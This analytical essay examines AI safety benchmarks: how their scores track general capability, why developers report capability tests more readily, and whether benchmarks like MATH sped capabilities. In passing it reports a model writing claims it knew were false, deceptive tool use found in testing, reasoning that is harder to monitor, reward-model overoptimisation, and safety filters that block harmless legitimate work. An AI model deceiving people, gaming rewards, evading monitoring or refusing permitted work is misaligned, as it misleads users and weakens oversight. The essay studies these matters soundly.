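| BBQ Ambiguous | 30.8% | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI, ethical violations | 8.3% | −52.9% |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | −79.2% | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | −65.6% | −66.8% |
| WMDP | −90.6% | −88.6% |

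Ren and colleagues say that the analysis generally doesn't change much with base models. That is true of ETHICS, sycophancy and WMDP, but BBQ Ambiguous changes sign and the jailbreak result shrinks by more than half. The jailbreak result changes because base models haven't been trained to refuse, so more capable ones are better at producing what the attacker wants. Chat models have had varying amounts of refusal training, which weakens the link with ability. A capabilities correlation therefore depends on the models tested as well as the benchmark.

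This group was small and rather uniform. With 26 models, a rough 95% interval for the −31.4% correlation on human-written jailbreaks runs from about −63% to +8%, so there may be no relationship. The interval for ETHICS runs from about 64% to 92%, so the main conclusion still holds. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the models as independent and eight of the 26 were different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5. The main results also exclude OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, because the team left out closed models for technical reasons. When they added GPT-4o in an appendix, it was clearly ahead of all the others.

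A property can also matter even if it improves with general ability. People who rely on a model for medical information need it to be truthful, whatever makes it so. And a correlation of 81.2% leaves about a third of the variation in TruthfulQA ranks unexplained (1 − 0.812² = 0.34), so two equally capable models can still differ in truthfulness. Ren and colleagues don't deny that truthfulness matters, but they argue that if it will improve anyway as developers pursue capability, safety researchers should spend their limited time on problems that won't. adamk and colleagues add that a high correlation may mean that a benchmark doesn't measure the property people worry about.

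That advice is sensible if the correlation lasts, but it may not. According to adamk and colleagues, TruthfulQA was less closely correlated with scale among weaker models, and they expected sycophancy to change in the same way. A problem that researchers leave for scaling to solve could come back in more capable models.

The claim that about half of safety benchmarks mainly track ability also depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. The main results cover 20 tests of language models, counting WMDP as one, and ten of them have correlations with general ability above 40%. Four of those ten are GPQA, QuALITY, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. GPQA's makers wrote it for oversight experiments and never offered a model's unaided score as a measure of safety. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure which answers people prefer, which some developers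 have called "alignment". Without these four tests, a substantial share is still above 40% (six of 16, including ETHICS and TruthfulQA).

Ren and colleagues also concluded that it is counterproductive to choose research problems by abstract argument about what advanced AI will be like, because such arguments are bad at predicting how safety benchmarks correlate with general ability. This broader conclusion is harder to defend. Their evidence is a set of lists of arguments for and against each research area, which Hendrycks wrote himself and headed "dubious". Asking researchers to predict the correlations in advance would have been a fairer test.

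### Should safety improve with scale?

Ren and colleagues base their advice on the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that as computing power gets cheaper, general methods that use it tend to overtake cleverer methods that don't. They conclude that safety researchers should avoid problems that larger models will solve anyway.

*The Sweet Lesson*, an essay replying to the same idea, argues what sounds like the opposite, that methods for making AI safe should get better as computing power grows. In debate, for example, two models argue for different answers in front of a judge, and a longer debate should make people more confident that the winner is right. Another of its examples is OpenAI's deliberative alignment, in which a model reasons about its safety rules before it answers and can improve with more time to think.

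The two positions are compatible, as adamk and colleagues explain in a footnote to their essay. Ren and colleagues were writing about which problems to choose, and the essay is about what a solution should look like. The essay's stated ideal is to find training techniques that make as many safety properties as possible improve with capability.

However, this makes a high correlation ambiguous. Suppose every developer adopted a defence against jailbreaks that worked better in larger models. HarmBench scores would then correlate with capability, as ETHICS scores do, but the correlation would be a sign that the defence had succeeded. One way to check whether the defence caused the correlation is to test models without it, much as the base models did for refusal training.

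Some safety methods eventually stop benefiting from more computing power. In a common form of training, developers train one model to get high ratings from a second model, which stands in for human judgement. A comment on *The Sweet Lesson* describes research in which the ratings kept rising after the true quality of the answers had started to fall. Using a larger second model reduced the gap between ratings and quality.

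### Newer models

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, came closest to repeating the comparison on newer models. They tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, including several from OpenAI, and later expanded some tests to about 40. They measured general ability with MMLU and GPQA, separately or combined.

| Safety measure | Number of models | Correlation with general ability |
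| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in invented scenarios | 21 | −44% |
| The same, with more models | 40 | −16% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 21 | 8% |
| The same, with more models | 41 | 34% |
| Spotting unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents, F1 score | 20 | 76% (MMLU only) |
| The same records, share of harmless ones recognised | 20 | 16% (MMLU only) |

The jailbreak results are more favourable to capable models than the 2024 results, when all three correlations were negative. That would fit shash42's point about safety training. But Wang and colleagues used different attacks and models, and the increase from 8% to 34% could be due to chance, as could the change in the blackmail results.

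Other testers have found that safeguards are improving. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that the effort experts needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40 for some kinds of request. The institute's testers still found weaknesses in every system. The institute also reports that the strength of the safeguards depended heavily on the developer, the type of harmful request and whether anyone could download the model.

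The lesson of the Brier score also applies to the last two rows of the table, which come from R-Judge, a test in which a model reads records of what an AI agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. R-Judge's usual score, F1, rewards a model for finding unsafe records and counts harmless ones only when the model wrongly labels them unsafe. F1 rises strongly with MMLU, but the share of harmless records that a model labels correctly hardly rises. A more basic flaw of F1 is that a program that labelled every record "unsafe" would score 0.69, better than five of the 21 real models, because about 53% of the records are unsafe.

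Wang and colleagues also show how unreliable correlations from a small group of models can be. The share of harmless records recognised had a correlation of 85% with MMLU across their first nine models, but only 16% across 20. The correlation between two safety tests went from −64% with seven models to 2% with 18.

Some results are good evidence that safety tests can measure something real besides general ability. Scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out malicious tasks, had a 72% correlation with resistance to jailbreaks after adjusting for general ability. The interval is wide, from 17% to 97%, and some agreement is unsurprising because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. Still, differences in MMLU and GPQA scores can't explain the correlation. However, AgentHarm counts a failed attempt to do harm as safe. The safest model in the main comparison,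 Llama 3.1 8B, was also one of the least capable, so some of its safety may have been incompetence.

Among the more capable models, scores for avoiding blackmail and leaks ranged from 0.01 to 1.00, where 1 is safest. Much of the variation in safety went with the developer. Two later benchmarks also suggest that capability is a poor guide to safety:

- *PropensityBench* (2025) tests how readily AI agents take dangerous actions. Its makers followed the advice to publish a correlation with general ability, and found one of only about 10%. They took their measure of ability from LMArena, the new name for Chatbot Arena, which Ren and colleagues had counted as a safety benchmark.
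- *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives safety scores from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 0.48, slightly below the 0.52 of V3.2, which doesn't reason at length before answering. A single pair can't settle whether reasoning affects safety.

A low correlation with ability doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues themselves stress. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for common patterns in how 134 models did on eight safety benchmarks. Models that did well on HarmBench also tended to do well on SORRY-Bench, another refusal test (a correlation of 89%). But models that did well on either tended to do badly on a test of whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful (correlations of −67% to −77%). A developer could therefore raise a model's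 HarmBench score by making it refuse more requests of every kind, which wouldn't make it more capable or much safer.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single "safety" score explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three separate factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. The names are approximate, since the truthfulness factor also includes a test of refusing harmful requests. The researchers didn't compare any of the factors with general ability, but their results make it doubtful that one correlation could sum up the relationship between capability and safety.

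All of these studies predate the leading models of late 2026.

### Does this explain the low uptake?

If a safety benchmark mostly measures what MMLU already measures, a developer has little reason to run it. This could explain why hardly any developers reported ETHICS scores. But if a benchmark's scores rise with capability, every new model looks better than the last, so developers might be keener to publish them. That could explain the early popularity of TruthfulQA.

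| Benchmark | Capabilities correlation | Reported use by developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | 82.2% | Hardly any, except through MMLU |
| TruthfulQA | 81.2% | OpenAI and Meta in 2023 |
| GPQA | 77.7% | Almost all leading developers |
| BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% | OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic in 2026 |
| HarmBench | −28.4% to −42.8% | Little |
| MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% | None found at OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI in 2026 |
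| WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% | xAI |

Neither explanation fits the whole table. GPQA and ETHICS have similar correlations with general ability, but only GPQA became a standard result. Among the tests with negative correlations, leading companies used BBQ and WMDP but not MACHIAVELLI. The use of WMDP is especially hard to explain as a search for flattering numbers, since xAI's results showed more knowledge of dangerous subjects in each new model.

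The correlations are more useful for judging how much information developers missed by skipping safety benchmarks. Developers who skipped ETHICS missed little, because they could get most of the same information from their MMLU scores. No capability benchmark would have replaced HarmBench or MACHIAVELLI, so developers who skipped those missed more unless they had comparable tests of their own.

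## Why were the capability tests adopted more readily?

Developers publish capability scores largely because their rivals do and because readers expect to compare them. No safety benchmark has become a similarly common standard for comparison. Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer scores that look like achievements over scores that look like faults, though the evidence for this is mixed. The low cost of running capability tests explains little of the difference in adoption.

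### Scores as advertising

In December 2023 Google's chief executive announced that a version of the company's new model, Gemini, had scored 90.0% on the MMLU benchmark and was the first model to outperform human experts on it. The experts' score of 89.8% was an estimate based partly on guesswork.

Google also used an unusual method to reach 90.0%. Gemini Ultra worked through each question 32 times. If enough of the answers agreed, the program took the most common one. Otherwise, it took the model's single most likely answer. Google's launch page compared the result with OpenAI's GPT-4 score of 86.4%, which came from the ordinary method of showing a model five solved questions and taking one answer. Google's technical report has figures for comparing the two models under the same method.

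| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five solved examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 attempts at each question | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 was ahead on the ordinary method and Gemini on Google's.

The following April, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said that a new Llama model was "already around 82 MMLU", using the benchmark's name as a unit of measurement. His figure was eight points below Google's, so he can't have quoted it for being the highest. The score let people place Llama, which anyone could download, on a scale they already knew.

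The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* describes such scores as a way to impress consumers, investors and fellow researchers. A Google spokesperson gave the news site a different reason, that academic benchmarks help researchers put the company's progress in context. When chief executives recite a score in public, they are using it for promotion. It is unclear whether this wins customers. Four business customers praise the model on OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra. Two cite results on their own internal benchmarks, and none mentions an exam.

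Safety results got much less publicity. Researchers told The Markup in 2024 that the big companies tested new models extensively for safety and bias but didn't advertise the scores on their marketing pages. One of the tests was RealToxicityPrompts, which gives a model the start of an innocent-looking sentence and measures how often it continues with something toxic. If the researchers were right, part of the gap in adoption reflects which results companies publicise rather than which tests they run.

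People also interpret capability and safety scores differently. A score of 57% is impressive on a very hard exam but worrying if it measures how often a model is honest. Even a good safety score draws attention to the remaining failures.

However, companies sometimes publish safety results that make them look bad. Most of Anthropic's competitors do not report results on MASK, but Anthropic reported that the model behind Claude Fable 5.1 was less honest on the test than its other recent models. When its instructions called for it, the model wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Its reasoning showed that it recognised these claims as false but considered them low-harm.

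Safety can also be a selling point. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" and gave alignment its own table of results. That table differs from the academic one in ways that fit the advertising explanation.

| GPT-6 Astra launch tables | Academic | Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests | 4 | 6 |
| Scores given for competitors' models | 13 of 16 possible | 3 of 24 possible |
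| Tests on which a competitor beat Astra | 1 | 0 |

In OpenAI's announcement, Astra has the best result on every alignment test for which OpenAI gives a comparison. OpenAI also admits that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but the announcement's results table doesn't include a measure of this.

### One exam, two numbers

Humanity's Last Exam comes close to a controlled test of these explanations, because a single run produces both a capability result and a result that bears on safety. Under the standard prompt, a model gives an answer and its confidence in that answer. Testers can then calculate accuracy and RMS calibration error, which measures how far the model's stated confidence departs from its actual success rate. Phan and colleagues reported both in their original paper. Both results come from the same questions and the same model, and they share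 nearly all of the cost, so none of these factors can explain why a developer would quote one result and leave out the other.

OpenAI's tables list an accuracy of 57.2% for Astra with tools. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 plots accuracy against cost at several levels of reasoning effort, with and without tools. Neither source includes a calibration error.

The calibration figures come from elsewhere. The exam's official leaderboard, which Scale AI hosts, gives a calibration error for 53 of its 55 results. Zhai and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration error for eight models, including two of Alibaba's own. This is a partial exception because Alibaba is a developer, but the figures appeared in an audit of the exam rather than in a model's launch material.

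Developers who don't report calibration omit useful information. Two models on the leaderboard have nearly the same accuracy, 20.3% and 21.6%, but their calibration errors are 34 and 72. Someone using the first model would have a much better idea of when to distrust it.

OpenAI's launch announcement for o3 and o4-mini gave their accuracy on the exam but not their calibration errors. Embarrassment doesn't seem to fully explain the omission. When the exam came out, models typically got less than 10% of the questions right and had calibration errors above 80%. But in April 2025, *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025), published by Scale AI, reported that these two models had significantly lower calibration errors than their predecessors, which was good news for OpenAI.

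Developers might also have a technical objection to reporting calibration error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, argues that it is not a proper measure of hallucination. A model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. A model that is always right but also states 0% confidence has an error of 100%, although it never hallucinates. This is a good reason not to call the number a hallucination rate, but a weaker reason not to report it, since people who read "90% sure" need to know how often such answers are correct.

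The same paper criticizes most benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, for giving no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model estimates that an answer has a 20% chance of being right. On the exam, guessing earns it 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so it should guess. AA-Omniscience, a factual test from Artificial Analysis, subtracts a point for each wrong answer. The same guess would lose the model 0.6 points on average (0.2 − 0.8), so it should abstain.

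Anthropic reports results on AA-Omniscience. The model behind Fable 5.1 had a net score of 0.57. According to Anthropic, the model abstained less often than its predecessor, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. This single case is weak evidence that a developer will publish a measure of overconfidence when it is built into a test's main score.

Convention is the explanation that best fits the exam's history. People usually compare models by accuracy, and the exam's makers helped establish that practice. On the leaderboard, Phan and colleagues say they want to emphasise calibration as an important metric, but they rank the models by accuracy.

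### The pull of a common yardstick

Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told The Markup that many benchmarks are low quality but become hard to abandon once they are popular, because people want to compare new models with earlier ones. In OpenAI's September 2026 table, for example, GPQA Diamond barely separates six models, which score between 92.6% and 96.0%, but it is the only academic test with a score for every model.

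A developer may value comparison enough to publish scores that make its model look worse than a competitor's. OpenAI listed its 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam next to three Claude models that scored between 63.6% and 65.0%, and Astra's 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index below Fable 5.1's 65.7. If OpenAI had left out the tests on which Anthropic was ahead, readers could have found those scores within days, because outsiders would run the same questions.

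The pressure has limits. The same table gives no Humanity's Last Exam score for OpenAI's own previous model, and three of the seven companies in the AI Index count reported three capability benchmarks or fewer. The pressure is probably strongest on companies competing for first place.

No safety test has enough users to create this kind of pressure. When only one company reports StrongREJECT, nobody notices that the others don't, and readers have no other scores to compare. A second company would gain little by reporting it too. This explains why the gap persists but not how it began. Much the same group released ETHICS and MMLU within about a month of each other in 2020, but only MMLU came into routine use. One plausible reason is that MMLU was useful to people building models. DeepMind used it in 2022 to compare its Chinchilla model, which scored 67.5%, with a model four times as large,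 which scored 60%. ETHICS had no comparable use, and its scores largely repeated what MMLU already showed.

Independent rankings reinforce the habit. The current Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations. Its only component devoted to anything like safety is the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, which counts for 5%. Another 5% comes from an office automation test in which an agent gets no credit for a task if it violates a guardrail. The remaining 90% measures capability.

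It is hard to tell whether such rankings shape what developers report or merely follow it. The leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam has displayed calibration errors since early 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic still don't quote them at launch. Displaying a measure on a well-known page is apparently not enough to get developers to report it if the ranking depends on a different measure.

### Are exams simply cheaper?

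Humanity's Last Exam describes itself as low-cost, since every question has a short answer that a program can check. MMLU and GPQA cost even less to run because the model only has to pick a letter. But MACHIAVELLI requires a model to play through text adventures, and HarmBench needs a set of attacks and a judge.

But ETHICS, BBQ and WMDP are also short questions with an answer key, and few developers report them. Developers also pay for expensive capability tests. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 fifteen times on each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0. It also quotes results from FrontierSWE v2, a test of long engineering projects that another company runs. That test has 34 tasks with five attempts at each, and the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours per task, so a full run could take up to 3,400 hours of model time.

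Even Humanity's Last Exam has become more expensive to run properly. Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 up to a million tokens (pieces of text) per question and used a second model to grade the answers and a third to check the transcripts for signs that Fable had found the exam's answers online.

Cost does not keep large developers from testing safety either. Anthropic runs about 4,100 automated investigations per model to search for bad behaviour, and most of them contain many separate conversations.

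Cost matters much more to outsiders. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some independent testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks. Several groups may share one connection with a cap on its use. One testing company, EquiStamp, was asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive said that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the flaws alone for a 40-flaw test would cost $2 million to $4 million, compared with a prize fund of $500,000 for Humanity's Last Exam.

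Outsiders also depend on the companies' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. Running MMLU on a released model doesn't require this goodwill.

### Is safety harder to measure in a standard way?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes the shortage of public safety rankings partly to the nature of the subject. Fairness, for instance, depends on context, so a measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a clinic. Suppose a disease affects 10% of one group and 5% of another. A perfect diagnostic test would flag people in the first group at twice the rate of the second, and a rule requiring equal rates would classify the test as biased. The same rule might be reasonable for a tool that shortlists equally qualified job applicants.

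This is a difficulty for fairness, but fairness is only part of the safety list. Stanford HAI also notes that refusals and resistance to jailbreaks apply more uniformly across uses, and that developers still vary widely in whether and how they report them.

Jailbreak resistance is also harder to score than exam answers, because an exam question stays equally difficult while an attacker can try harder. A model that blocks every attack from an amateur may fail within an hour against a professional, so a refusal score means little without a description of the attacker. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" in normal use on AILuminate, a safety test from the industry group MLCommons, but every model did worse when testers tried to jailbreak it.

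Published attacks also become less informative as tests over time. Once a jailbreak is public, a developer can train the model to resist it, and the score rises even if a slightly different attack would still work. OpenAI's adapted version of StrongREJECT stopped being informative when GPT-5 scored over 99%, and OpenAI moved to a private test. Capability tests also become less informative, through saturation and contamination, but when this happened to MMLU and MATH, developers moved to other tests that outsiders could run. The need for new tests therefore explains why companies change their safety tests, but not why the replacements are private.

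Developers report the Virology Capabilities Test more widely than any other safety tool from these researchers. The risk that an attacker could use a high score to choose a model hasn't stopped them from publishing results. Most of the danger lies in the questions and answers, which the test's makers can keep private while a company publishes its score.

### Tests made at home

Anthropic says that it ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house, and all six alignment results in OpenAI's launch table come from tests that OpenAI built or adapted. One good reason for this is that a developer can draw on information that outsiders don't have, such as what people ask its models. OpenAI used the mix of conversations that people had with GPT-5.2 to estimate that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about one violation in every 2,100 outputs. No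 public benchmark could have produced this estimate, because it depends on private conversations and on the company's own rules.

A developer can also test for the faults of its earlier models. When OpenAI checked GPT-5.4 for deceptive behaviours, it included one called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which it had first found in GPT-5.1. An outside academic would have been unlikely to think of testing for it.

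Companies use many in-house capability tests alongside the shared ones. OpenAI's launch tables include GPQA and FrontierMath as well as its own tests of design, data science and database work, each with at least one Claude score. The alignment table, however, contains no shared tests.

Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI added an explanation of which alignment tests it had built after training the model and how one of them related to that training. It also noted that passing its tests without failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Outsiders would need all this information to interpret the model's perfect scores, and only OpenAI could provide it.

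Companies may prefer their own tests because those tests measure the right thing, because nobody else can check them, or both. The published record is not enough to determine which.

### Methods cost capability points

Adopting a safety method may lower a model's capability scores. For example, Claude Fable 5's filters can pass risky questions to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded it in about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions from tests such as GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

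Fable 5 still came first in the index when Opus answered the intercepted questions, but it fell a long way on rankings that counted refusals as failures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its official tests on the model because Anthropic's terms required the company to retain the data, which would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

The filters affect customers as well as scores. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reduced false alarms but kept a wide safety margin, and it says the filters will still block some harmless requests. OpenAI also warns that Astra's safety checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

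This is strong evidence that methods take more resources than tests. But both companies committed those resources to their own safeguards. The resources required explain why a developer would be slow to add a safety method, but not why it would choose an in-house design over circuit breakers or unlearning. Developers may prefer their own methods because they can adapt them to their models and fix them when they fail, though no developer has published a comparison.

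### Attempts to close the gap

Several organisations have tried to create standard tests and public rankings for safety, like those that already exist for capability. If the lack of these were the main obstacle, developers should have started to report more results from shared safety tests.

MLCommons first scored 14 leading chatbots in a 2024 trial. Five were rated "High Risk", but the group didn't say which, so the scores put no pressure on anyone. It also warned against treating the results as real safety signals. AILuminate, the full version released that December, named the models. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad specialist advice, and keeps half of its roughly 24,000 prompts private so that developers can't train on them. It grades each model from "Poor" to "Excellent", mostly by comparison with a set of reference models.

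HELM Safety, which Stanford researchers launched in November 2024, ran existing tests in the same way on every model. Its five tests included BBQ and HarmBench, so it applied two of the neglected benchmarks to many models whose developers had never reported results on them.

The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition offered $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks, half of what the Center and Scale AI had offered for questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The hacking test Cybench won a prize in April 2025. Developers did use Cybench, but the prize can't have been the cause, because Anthropic had already reported it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February. By September 2026, Anthropic had moved on to ExploitBench and other newer tests in the cybersecurity section of its card. Prizes increase the supply of benchmarks, but a lack of benchmarks was never the main problem.

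The Center also runs a public dashboard that shows safety results beside capability results. Its risk measures include miscalibration on Humanity's Last Exam, which no earlier ranking had used.

None of this has visibly changed what the leading developers report. OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra don't mention AILuminate, HELM Safety or the dashboard, and neither does the table of contents of Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1. In early 2026, more than a year after AILuminate and HELM Safety appeared, the AI Index found a wide gap between capability and safety reporting. Its list of tests included neither, so the count can't show whether developers used them, but it does show that they hadn't turned to BBQ or HarmBench instead. Still, readers can now look up safety results that no developer chose to publish.

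The law has had a clearer effect, though not on shared benchmarks. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to evaluate their models for serious risks and report the results to regulators. Neither requires companies to run a particular benchmark or publish a score that readers can compare with a competitor's.

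Anthropic now has a compliance framework that covers both regimes, and says it engages external evaluators as part of it. It had used outside testers before either regime applied, so the law may mainly have formalised an existing practice. The law's influence seems more likely at xAI, which released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and published one on 20 August, less than three weeks after the EU's duties for such models took effect. But researchers at rival companies had also publicly criticised xAI for the omission, so the law may not have been the reason.

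Laws that require a developer to have a framework don't necessarily require it to include numerical limits. In June 2026, with both regimes in force, xAI adopted the framework that dropped its numerical limit on the MASK dishonesty rate.

### How well the evidence supports each explanation

Developers have said very little about why they choose one benchmark over another, so any claim about their motives is partly conjecture. The table ranks the explanations by how well they fit what companies did.

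| Rank | Explanation | Evidence | Weak point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Developers report what their rivals report | Good: OpenAI published scores below Anthropic's, and developers quote accuracy but not calibration from the same exam | Doesn't explain why MMLU caught on first |
| 2 | Methods cost more than tests because they alter the product | Good: Fable 5's filters lowered its scores and blocked harmless requests | Applies only to methods |
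| 3 | Capability scores advertise a model, and safety scores reveal faults | Mixed: chief executives quoted MMLU, and OpenAI's alignment table is uniformly favourable | Anthropic published a worse MASK result, and OpenAI passed over good news on calibration |
| 4 | Developers prefer their own safety tests | Good that they do; conjecture as to why | They also have their own capability tests but still report shared ones |
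| 5 | Refusal scores depend on the attacker, and attacks go stale | Good as a problem of measurement; conjecture as a cause of low reporting | Capability tests wear out too, and public ones replace them |
| 6 | Independent leaderboards mostly rank capability | Conjecture: the rankings may follow developers' habits | A leaderboard has shown calibration since 2025 with little effect |
| 7 | Fairness depends on context | Plausible, but only for fairness | Most of the safety tests measure something else |
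| 8 | Exams are cheap to run and grade | Weak for developers, stronger for outside testers | Developers skip cheap safety tests and run expensive capability tests |
| 9 | Some results are too hazardous to publish | Weak | The virology test is the most widely reported of these safety tools |

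## Did these benchmarks speed up AI capabilities?

These benchmarks probably sped up AI capabilities, but nobody has measured by how much. The clearest evidence is that OpenAI used problems from MATH to train GPT-4 and to build a model that checks mathematical reasoning step by step. For MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, the evidence is mostly that developers cared about the scores. Developers also had substitutes for all three, which limits how much difference any one benchmark can have made.

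### The rule Hendrycks proposed

Hendrycks has argued that safety researchers should try not to advance general capabilities. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) used the term "capabilities externality" for a gain in general ability that is a side effect of safety work. They reasoned that a more intelligent model may avoid more accidents but may also do more harm if it has bad aims or a malicious user. A researcher who raises a safety score by making the model smarter therefore hasn't clearly reduced total risk.

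They wanted researchers to measure first how much a method improves some safety property, and then how it affects general ability, such as accuracy on the image-recognition test ImageNet. At a minimum, they wanted safety to improve relative to capabilities. They thought more cautious researchers should aim to leave general capabilities roughly unchanged.

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrated this with a graph of image models' ImageNet accuracy against their skill at anomaly detection, which means noticing pictures unlike those they learned to recognise. AUROC measures this skill as the chance that a model rates a random anomalous picture as stranger than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%. AUROC tends to rise with accuracy, roughly along a line, but even at 100% accuracy that line would reach only about 88%.

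The invented figures below use a simple line with the same end point, where the expected AUROC is 38 plus half the accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC expected from accuracy | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 76% | 76% | 76% | 0 |
| After a capabilities method | 84% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| After a safety method | 76% | 80% | 76% | +4 |

Both methods raise the safety score by four points. The capabilities method only moves the model along the line, to the safety score expected at its new accuracy. The safety method lifts the model above the line, and if every developer adopted that method, the whole line would shift upwards. Two years later, Ren and colleagues applied the same idea to benchmarks.

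Hendrycks and Mazeika also responded to researchers who say they have to advance capabilities to study the dangers of advanced AI. They wrote that many neglected safety problems can be studied without advancing capabilities, and that safety researchers can leave capabilities to the rest of the field, which already works on them extensively.

### How the benchmarks fare under the rule

MMLU and MATH came out before Hendrycks published the rule, so releasing them didn't break it. Humanity's Last Exam came out almost three years after the rule.

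The two measurements suit a method because it changes a model. A benchmark doesn't change the model, so taken literally, they would show that it has no effect on capabilities. But Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted researchers to consider indirect effects too. They listed competitive pressure among the indirect causes of accidents, and they wrote that good benchmarks make research goals concrete and "spur large community research efforts". If benchmarks do that for safety research, a capability benchmark should do it for capabilities research.

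Hendrycks and colleagues released training material along with the MATH test and published a measurement of how much it helped. They assembled over 100,000 exercises from Khan Academy, a free teaching website, and generated about 5 million more with the mathematics program Mathematica. A version of GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters that had trained on these exercises scored 5.4% on MATH. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, trained on the MATH problems but not on the exercises, scored 5.6%. The exercises thus improved the score about as much as making the model 130 times larger. Training on the worked solutions as well as the answers raised accuracy by a further 10% in relative terms.

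Those are gains in general ability, with no measured gain in safety, so MATH fails both versions of the rule. The scores were so low that the gains themselves had no practical importance, but the makers released the material so that others could make further gains.

MMLU is easier to defend because it came without a large training set. Humanity's Last Exam improved on MMLU by giving developers a calibration error to reduce as well as an accuracy score to raise, though most developers quoted only the accuracy.

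Hendrycks doesn't seem to have explained in public how his capability benchmarks fit his rule. MATH is hard to exempt because, in a January 2023 LessWrong discussion, he counted reasoning, planning and research among the general capabilities that safety work should avoid advancing. He could argue that measuring an ability is different from improving it. That argument would cover MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam fairly well, but not MATH, which was released with 23 gigabytes of training exercises.

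### MATH as training material

A benchmark can speed up capabilities most directly by giving developers something to train on. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI disclosed that it had mixed problems from the training sets of MATH and GSM8K into the training data for GPT-4, then its best model, to improve the model's mathematical reasoning. These problems made up a tiny fraction of the data, and OpenAI held some of them back. The report doesn't give a score for GPT-4 trained without the benchmark problems, so their effect is unknown.

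Two months later OpenAI published a project that relied on MATH much more heavily. The aim of *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) was a model that could judge each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The work had three stages:

1. A large language model wrote solutions to MATH training problems. The researchers kept those that reached the official answer and trained the model on them, so that it would write one step per line.
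2. People read new solutions by this model and marked whether each step was correct and reasonable.
3. A second model learned to predict those marks. It could then score the steps of a solution that no person had read.

The second model is called a process reward model. The people in stage 2 produced about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions. OpenAI wanted more problems than the 7,500 in MATH's training set, so it moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into training, which put 96% of the benchmark in the training set and left 500 problems for testing.

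Other researchers then built on the marks, which make up a dataset called PRM800K. *OpenR* (2024), an open-source framework for reasoning with language models, used PRM800K and two other datasets to train its own checker. The checker reads a problem and a solution and predicts a plus or a minus after each step.

Human labels for each step of a solution are expensive, so researchers looked for ways to do without them. *LeanPRM* (2026), a paper on checking proofs, lists several. Math-Shepherd, from 2023, judges a step by how often a model that continues from it reaches the official answer. If a model finishes a solution eight times from the third line and six attempts reach that answer, the third line is probably sound. If none do, it probably contains a mistake. OmegaPRM produces more of these labels by searching a tree of possible continuations. RL Tango uses no step labels and trains its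 checker on rewards for the final outcome.

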